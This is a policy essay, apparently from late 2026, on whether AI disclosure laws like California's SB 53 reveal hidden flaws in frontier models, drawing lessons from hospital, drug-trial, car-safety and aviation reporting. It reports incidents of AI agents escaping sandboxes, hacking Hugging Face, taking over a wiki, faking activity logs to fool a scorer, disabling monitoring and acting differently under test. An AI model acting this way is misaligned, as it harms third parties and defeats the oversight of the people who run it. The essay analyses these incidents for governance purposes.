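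Much therefore depends on criteria that the agency has yet to write. An earlier draft was ambitious. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), it would have set up a commission to write two kinds of standard, one for minimum legal compliance and one for systems that substantially exceeded it. Verifiers would have needed the ability to identify foreseeable risks in a system in operation and decide whether it needed continuing monitoring. Lawmakers later gave the leading role to the agency instead of the commission.

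AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a public AI Auditor Registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to CalMatters, a June version of the bill would also let people report misconduct by registered auditors. Registration could discourage sham audits, but it is more than two years away, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that a separate Californian regime would further fragment AI rules.

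The definition of a covered AI audit also limits how many flaws these audits are likely to find. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Since SB 53 sets no minimum for testing, an auditor could confirm that a developer had every required control without testing the model.

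## Have disclosure laws brought hidden flaws to light?

So far, there is no public case of a hidden flaw first coming to light because SB 53 or any other AI disclosure law made a company report it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, found that the public had learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, companies that AI agents had broken into, and AI developers' own announcements.

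The record is short, since California's duties are less than a year old and those in New York and Illinois have yet to begin.

System cards are the closest thing to an exception, because they can also serve as the release reports SB 53 requires. The card for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed the incidents that occurred during internal use. But Anthropic published detailed system cards before the law passed, so it would probably have published this one anyway.

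### What the state may know

California's Office of Emergency Services may know of flaws that the public doesn't, because companies' incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks are confidential. If five to eight large developers have each filed a summary after every quarter, the office now holds 15 to 24 of them.

The first official summary of incident reports is due in 2027. A count of zero would show that companies reported nothing in the rule's first year, but not whether they had anything to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53, Mission Local reported. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed models escaping containment, which didn't mean that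 other developers had no such cases. Meta published cases of its own soon afterwards.

New York will have the same problem because, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), its reports are also exempt from public records law.

SB 53's reporting rules are meant to give the government and the public "timely and accurate information", according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The public has not learned of any incident through these rules, and outsiders can't tell whether the government has received such information.

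### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the law's first big test. Arnold and Llerena rule out the three categories of critical safety incident that require actual harm, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves the deception category, which applies only if all its conditions are met.

First, the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it possible but uncertain that this had happened. The agents had got round restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information, but nobody had said publicly whether the agents hid what they were doing. An agent that simply uses every available means to finish a task may not be deceiving anyone. The evidence of deception became stronger in August,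 when METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs and mostly been trying to learn how to fool an automated scorer.

The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the law's wording favours Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exclusion. Under that reading, the breach could still count because, as far as they knew, OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

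The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". An agent that can hack on its own could do more damage than one that can't, but Arnold and Llerena note that the same is true of most improvements in capability. They also consider a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries far short of the mass casualties or huge losses in the statute. Someone could reply that hundreds of agents attacking a company without human direction is the sort of warning the law should cover. The statute supports this reading by listing cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the routes to catastrophe, but a company's lawyer could reasonably disagree with it.

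Requiring all three conditions makes it much easier to conclude that no report is due. If a lawyer thinks each condition is 60% likely to hold and treats them as independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.6³, or about 22%.

State officials also concluded that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a good reason to exclude the theft of customer records from OpenAI, but a weaker one for excluding an attack that OpenAI's own models carried out. The office's reading isn't final, since the attorney general enforces the law and a court could interpret it differently.

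Even a mandatory report might have revealed little. Arnold and Llerena list details that California's brief form would leave out, including how hard the test environment was to escape and whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before. If OpenAI had been asked about earlier incidents and answered honestly, it would have disclosed the message board that staff noticed in May.

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, according to GovAI, and the European Commission has confirmed receiving a report about the German wiki. These are the closest known cases of authorities learning about a hidden flaw through a disclosure law. But neither report is public, and GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with each other.

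### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The published documents have been more useful to outsiders than the confidential ones. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, compared the release with OpenAI's published safety framework and accused the company of breaking SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's claim that the framework required special safeguards at that risk level to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

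OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had given the same condition in the safety report it published with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

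Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed. He thought the framework was clear and that OpenAI should have followed it or changed it before the release. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model already led benchmarks for working alone. OpenAI had said it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

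The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no public ruling has settled the dispute. OpenAI's timing weakens its position, since it published the clarification together with the model that needed it. But the framework is hard to enforce when even OpenAI, which wrote it, calls it ambiguous. That difficulty gives companies another reason to write their frameworks vaguely.

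Publication let an outside group with no access to the model compare OpenAI's promise with the company's account of its conduct within days, and SB 53 gave the promise legal force. The resulting dispute also drew attention to a gap in OpenAI's testing, because the need for safeguards depended on an ability that the company couldn't measure directly. But the complaint didn't reveal a flaw in GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders can catch a company skipping a safeguard by comparing its documents, but they can't find misbehaviour that the documents don't mention.

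### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how carefully it tested them. It also alleges that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that the company broke its internal policies.

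Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards.

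The complaint's caption cites two much older and broader laws, California's Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another law. The state did not need a disclosure law to bring this case, though, and SB 53's main sanction is a fine, which wouldn't by itself force OpenAI to test its models differently.

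The lawsuit has also revealed information that the reporting rules did not. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published far fewer cases. The complaint also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public material and redacted messages about selected incidents. These are one side's allegations, and "lost control" could mean anything from a blocked web request to a break-in. But if the number is roughly right, the public never learned of most of the known cases.

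Four advocacy groups had filed a private suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX four days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police, citing the BBC and ABC News for these in its footnotes. Officials elsewhere have also had to ask for information. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI be more open about the breach, according to Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

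### Can a duty to report discourage looking?

A company doesn't have to report a flaw it never finds, so a reporting law could make companies search less. Suppose an extra search costs c and has a probability p of finding a serious flaw. Finding the flaw early saves the company b, but reporting it costs r in scrutiny, legal risk and delay. The search pays for itself only if:

p × (b − r) > c

In an invented example, a $2 million search has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, and finding it early saves the company $50 million. Without a duty to report, the search is worth $5 million on average, which is $3 million more than it costs. If the company must report the flaw and doing so costs it $40 million, the search is worth only $1 million on average. That is less than the search costs, so a company that cares only about money will skip it.

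The lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that r can be large. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, as well as research OpenAI published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

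However, companies have strong reasons of their own to look for flaws, and b grows if outsiders are likely to find a flaw anyway. Anthropic, for example, searched 481 million transcripts after the Hugging Face breach and published what it found. But reporters and legislators were watching closely at the time, and according to disputed reports, people at OpenAI resisted a wider investigation of the wiki incident. The incentive problem is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured how much it reduces testing.

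One of the three main replies is to set minimum tests, so that a company can't avoid reporting a flaw by not looking for it. This is the most direct answer, but the tests have to be updated as models change. Otherwise, a company could pass the same tests every year while its new models developed flaws that the tests didn't cover.

Another is to protect companies that report early. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which would lighten the legal consequences for companies that report candidly and promptly. Arnold and Llerena would let companies anonymise and combine some of their reports. Both ideas reduce r. But a safe harbour would need limits, or a company could report a danger and carry on as before. Anonymous reports make it harder to check whether a particular company fixed its problem.

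The last reply is to issue reports on a regular schedule instead of tying them to releases. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that this saves time and removes the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch. A tester who finds something odd the week before a launch could then investigate it without delaying the release paperwork. California's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use already follow a regular schedule.

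### Proposals for reform

GovAI proposes requiring developers to report near misses as well as harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. Developers would also have to report incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and serious incidents would require independent investigations. GovAI also proposes making it easier to trace an agent to its developer, specifying which records companies must keep, and checking that they fix what went wrong.

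OpenAI wants different changes. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that in August the company called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". It had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to be required to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to follow stronger security rules throughout development. These changes would help a company find and contain a flaw, but the company could still keep the flaw secret unless the law also widened the reporting rule.

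California's November report goes furthest. It recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommends expanding incident reporting, letting the state order an emergency shutdown, and allowing limits on AI that designs its own successors. None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

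Some of this would bring back parts of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill and SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He was then running for Congress and had an obvious interest in defending his bill. An annual audit could easily have missed a swarm that formed in May and attacked in July, but an auditor might still have noticed that OpenAI wasn't running its monitors on its hacking tests.

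### Cost, secrecy and too many reports

OpenAI says its stronger safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect established companies from smaller rivals that can't afford to comply. His objection deserves some weight because his business might benefit from the rules. It applies less to SB 53's heavier duties, which start at $500 million in revenue, than to California's new proposal for standards that cover every AI developer. Kimura still thinks the protections may be necessary.

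Companies may object to disclosure. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has sued to block another California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argues that the law violates the US Constitution by taking its trade secrets and forcing it to speak. Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, expects similar arguments against future transparency laws, but notes that OpenAI and Anthropic complied without suing. Confidential reports to a state office would be easier to defend than public ones, but the state would have to share at least the technical lessons so that other developers could learn from them.

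A wider rule could also produce more reports than the state can read. If each of five to eight large developers had 80 incidents to report, as OpenAI reportedly did, the office would receive 400 to 640. At an invented rate of one working day per report, that would take two or three full-time analysts, which seems affordable. Thousands of reports would be much harder to handle, and the private lawsuit refers to press accounts of companies investigating thousands of possible incidents. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California has to decide early how to triage incident information. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a fuller account later, or only when officials ask for one. This would also let developers deal with the emergency before writing it up.

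### Which remedies would have caught the 2026 incidents?

The proposals would have applied at different points, and some would have revealed a flaw to outsiders without preventing any harm. The judgements in this table are rough because they depend on how lawmakers wrote the rules.

| Incident | Reporting of near misses and internal use | Mandatory monitoring in training and tests | Independent testing at every stage |
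|---|---|---|---|
| Agents breach Hugging Face | Perhaps a warning to the state beforehand | Probably an alert before the breach | Uncertain; the behaviour appeared in large groups of agents |
| Agents take over a German wiki | A report once staff understood it | Probably, if it covered those runs | Unlikely |
| Long-horizon model gets round restrictions | A report, though OpenAI had already found the flaw | OpenAI was already monitoring | Uncertain; OpenAI's own tests missed it |
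| Agents leave the bounds of outside tests | Only if testers also had to report | Yes at AISI, whose monitoring caught it | No; these incidents happened during independent testing |
| OpenAI grades models' reasoning by accident | Only if the rule covered training faults | Unlikely | Perhaps, if testers checked the training set-up |

For the incident in the first row, whether a report would have been due before the attack depends on the length of the deadline and when it starts. OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board after an alert on June 27, and the attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. If a near-miss rule had given OpenAI California's 15 days from June 27, the report would have been due on July 12, a day after the attack began. With New York's 72 hours, it would have been due on June 30. If the 15 days had started with the first sightings around May 26, it would have been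 due by about June 10.

If a report had been required, someone would have had to write down that agents were communicating without permission and reaching the internet, and a senior person would probably have had to approve the text. The report would not have stopped the tests by itself, but writing and approving it might have brought the finding to people who would. The rule would have to depend on observable events, such as unauthorised internet access. The June responders didn't think the message board was serious enough to halt the run, so they probably wouldn't have reported it under a rule that asked them to judge the risk of catastrophe.

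A legal duty to monitor would have been more direct, because it would probably have made OpenAI run its existing monitors on the hacking tests. It still wouldn't have guaranteed a good response, as the June alert showed.

GovAI's less prominent proposals would have helped too. A record-keeping rule might have preserved the first message board, which OpenAI wiped when it rebuilt the server. An independent investigation with a scope set by law could have examined what OpenAI knew in May and how well its safeguards worked, both of which OpenAI excluded from METR's review. Better tracing of agents might have mattered even more. Hugging Face had cut off its attackers by July 13 but didn't learn whose they were until July 20. The moderator who was deleting the agents' pages on the German wiki in June could have written to OpenAI the same day if the traffic had carried a reliable label.

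## What have disclosure mandates achieved in other industries?

The AI disclosure laws are too new to judge by their results, but hospitals, drug companies and carmakers have had to report their failures for much longer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also draws on the experience of older industries. Governor Newsom had asked three experts for advice on governing AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, and their working group published the report a few months before SB 53 became law.

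### The cases California's advisers chose

The report's three main cases are the internet, tobacco and energy. In 1988 a student's runaway program infected 5 to 10% of the computers on the internet within a day. Experts had warned about weak security years earlier, but the network's design was already hard to change. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should act while a technology is young.

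Tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research while telling the public that the science was uncertain. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming fairly accurately while the company called such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from these two cases that companies should disclose what they know about risks and that independent experts should check it. They add that they don't mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

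Tobacco and oil companies already knew their products were dangerous, so making them publish their research would have revealed the danger. The same requirement wouldn't reveal a flaw that an AI developer hasn't found. The report's three shorter cases, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, mainly show that an industry can thrive under safety rules. Hospitals, clinical trials, cars and aviation offer better evidence on whether reporting reveals problems.

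### Hospitals miss most of the harm they have to track

American hospitals that accept Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, must track harm to patients and analyse its causes. They rely heavily on incident reports from staff. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) measured how much harm those reports miss in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012).

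Investigators took a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records, and doctors reviewed the 420 cases that looked suspicious. They found 302 instances of harm caused by medical care, including infections and fatal bleeding. The investigators then asked the hospitals which of these events their reporting systems had captured. Every hospital that replied had a reporting system, but the systems had captured only 40 of the 293 events the replies covered (14%). Of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient, staff had reported two.

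Administrators said staff probably hadn't recognised most of the missing events as reportable, for example because nobody had made an obvious mistake or the harm was a known side effect. Staff reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. Another 25% of all events went unreported even though staff usually reported events of that kind. Even if staff had reported all of these, the systems would have captured only 38% of events.

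Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events, and only five led to policy changes. The 14% reporting rate may be slightly too low, because the investigators contacted the hospitals roughly two years after the events and some hospitals may have been reluctant to hand over sensitive records.

Even in hospitals with strong safety programmes, reporting systems missed almost all adverse events in a smaller study by Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*. They searched 795 patient records from three such hospitals in three ways. In the most thorough, trained reviewers looked for "triggers", such as an antidote or an abnormal laboratory result, and checked whether each one pointed to harm. A doctor then reviewed their findings. This method found 354 of the 393 events in the study. An automated search of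 diagnosis codes found 35, and the hospitals' own reporting systems found four.

The inspector general repeated the national study with patients discharged in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the detailed figures.

| Patients | Harm events checked | Captured by the hospitals' systems |
|---|---|---|
| October 2004, three hospitals | 393 | 4 (1%) |
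| October 2008, national sample | 293 | 40 (14%) |
| October 2018, national sample | 266 | 94 (35%), with another 16% unclear |

The latest figure, which rose to 35%, also includes events that hospitals found without a staff report. Hospitals found 54% of the captured events by reviewing medical records and 40% through real-time patient monitoring. They may therefore have improved more at searching for harm than at getting staff to report it.

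Hospitals also had to report some of this harm to Medicare's administrators or to their state. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, the rules covered 15 of the 94 captured events, and hospitals reported five. The mandatory reports therefore included just under 2% of the 266 events.

### Registering a trial before its results are known

Disclosure rules in medicine require researchers to enter a clinical trial in a public registry and name its main outcome in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure. If researchers test it on ten independent measures, the chance that it appears to work on at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

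*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards did. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

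That pattern fits the theory that registration stopped researchers from choosing their outcomes, but other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute became more involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show what caused the drop. Their best evidence for registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some measure other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose which measure to emphasize, nearly half of the later trials might have claimed success, not far below the 57% of earlier trials that did.

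A 2007 law went further by requiring companies to post results, with fines of up to $10,000 a day. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) covers 142 trials behind 37 newly approved drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions. The share of trials with posted results rose from 10% before the law to 100% after it. Before the law, 29 trials had negative or unclear results. Ten of these never appeared in a journal, and seven appeared with a misleading interpretation. After the law, only six trials had such results. All six appeared in journals, one of them with a misleading interpretation.

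This is the clearest success among the four industries. The law gave doctors and patients access to these results, which the companies already knew and the US drug regulator had seen when it approved the drugs.

Evidence from medicine as a whole is weaker. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) compared 322 trials and found that those not registered in advance tended to show larger benefits, but the difference could have been due to chance. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of cancer drugs were as likely as unregistered ones to favour the new drug. Late registration may partly explain these findings. Only 74 of the 225 registered trials in the Dechartres sample were registered before they started or within a month afterwards.

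Before running its release tests, an AI developer could register them in the same way, listing each test and what would count as failure. That would make it harder to leave a bad result out of the system card. But registration wouldn't reveal a flaw that none of the listed tests could detect.

### How a regulator missed a deadly ignition switch

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, collects complaints from drivers and "early warning" reports from carmakers. It received both about a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars but failed to identify the defect for years. The switch turned too easily, so a driver's knee could knock the key out of position, which could shut off the engine and disable the air bags just before a crash.

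GM knew about the faulty ignition switch. According to an exhibit list from the U.S. House of Representatives (2014), GM closed one internal inquiry because no solution represented an "acceptable business case". The list also shows that NHTSA asked GM about deaths in the company's early warning report for the third quarter of 2005.

By 2007 NHTSA also had the explanation. Its investigators had reviewed a Wisconsin state trooper's crash report that correctly linked the failed air bag to the switch, according to Fox Business' *House Report*. That September, the head of the team that screens for defects proposed a formal investigation. NHTSA turned it down despite 29 complaints and four deaths, according to The Safety Record's *GM and NHTSA's "Magic Formula"*, a blog post by a safety consultancy. Staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee found that NHTSA had also commissioned three investigations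 of crashes in which a Chevrolet Cobalt's air bags failed, without noticing what the crashes had in common.

GM began its recall in February 2014. It eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, and the switches were linked to more than 110 deaths, according to the transport department's inspector general (DOT OIG) in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015).

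NHTSA told the Los Angeles Times (*'Pattern' of problems seen in GM cars, but regulators declined to act*, 2014) that the data it had in 2007 did not justify a formal investigation, and that GM had only recently provided evidence directly linking the switch to the air bags. GM knew more than NHTSA, but the trooper had made the same link seven years earlier using public records and one wrecked car.

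Like OpenAI's responders in June 2026, NHTSA had the right facts but didn't act on them. Its priorities may have contributed to this mistake. In testimony to the Senate, the DOT OIG said that NHTSA's defects office emphasised issues most likely to lead to a recall. This saves effort on weak cases but favours defects that investigators already understand over unfamiliar patterns that need more work. In 2016 the DOT OIG found that the office had drawn up a training plan for its investigators but hadn't carried it out.

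### Protecting pilots who admit mistakes

Reports of near misses are hard to collect because the person who made the mistake may be the only one who knows about it. In American aviation, pilots and other staff can report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to Bommasani and colleagues, NASA runs the system for the aviation regulator and keeps the reports confidential. People who report also get limited immunity from punishment. A pilot who flew at the wrong altitude after a confusing instruction can therefore describe what happened without giving the regulator evidence against her. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

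It is much less clear how many accidents this prevents. Bommasani and colleagues write that incident reporting can prevent costly accidents and recalls, but give no estimate for aviation. Flying has become much safer since the system began in the 1970s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved too. The number of reports isn't a good measure either. Some hospital administrators told the HHS OIG that a rise in reports can mean that more is going wrong or that people are reporting more of it. Nobody has shown how many lives the aviation system saves, so the case for it rests on the information it gathers.

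### What makes reporting work

A busy person can apply a good reporting trigger without working out what caused the event. For example, a nurse knows when a patient has fallen, but may not know whether an infection counts as harm from treatment. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow list of reportable events and revising it as reports come in, because a very broad rule can bring in so many reports that important ones get missed. But a narrow list may exclude new kinds of failure, and hidden flaws are likely to be new.

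A company also shouldn't be the only one to decide whether a disclosure rule applies to it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York law on AI under which companies decided this for themselves and many disclosed nothing. The 2007 drug law was easier to enforce for the trials that Zou and colleagues studied, because the regulator already knew about those trials and could see when results were missing.

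An independent check shows how much the reports leave out. Without the reviews of patient records, hospitals could have taken a low number of reports as a sign of safe care. The check can use a small sample, as when the inspector general estimated the national rate of harm from 780 patients out of nearly a million.

Reports also need analysts who can connect them, as the ignition switch case showed, and that can be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory incident reports.

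Protection helps when people know about a problem but fear the consequences of reporting it. It would probably have helped less in hospitals, where most of the reasons administrators gave for missing reports were about not recognising harm, though administrators may be poor judges of how much people fear them. Aviation's immunity also protects individuals, so its record is better evidence for protecting an AI company's engineers than for a safe harbour for the company itself.

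### How far the comparison extends to AI

Hospitals treat millions of patients and see the same kinds of harm repeatedly, so reviewers know what to look for and can calculate rates. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a serious flaw may appear once, in a form nobody has seen before. A regulator can't wait for 29 complaints about the same defect if the first incident could be very damaging.

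AI models also change faster than cars. GM sold vehicles with the faulty switch for years, which gave investigators time to compare crashes. A developer may replace a model within months, before a pattern is clear, although the new model may have the same flaw.

The biggest difference is that an AI model, unlike an ignition switch, may behave better when it recognises a test. The closest parallel is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers discovered the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. But Volkswagen's engineers had written that software on purpose, so someone at the company knew what to disclose, whereas perhaps nobody at an AI company knows what to disclose about a frontier model.

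In other respects, AI should be easier to oversee. There are so few companies that a regulator could examine all of them closely. Developers can also keep complete transcripts of what their models do, whereas a hospital record contains only what someone wrote down or a machine measured. Outside reviewers could therefore copy the hospital studies by searching a random sample of transcripts from internal use for serious incidents and checking how many the company had already recorded. If they found 50 and the company had recorded seven of them, its system would have captured 14%, the same share as the hospitals in 2008. Reviewers would need to oversample risky work, such as hacking tests, because a small random sample would contain few serious incidents. They would also miss any flaw that leaves the transcript looking normal, so the true share could be even lower.
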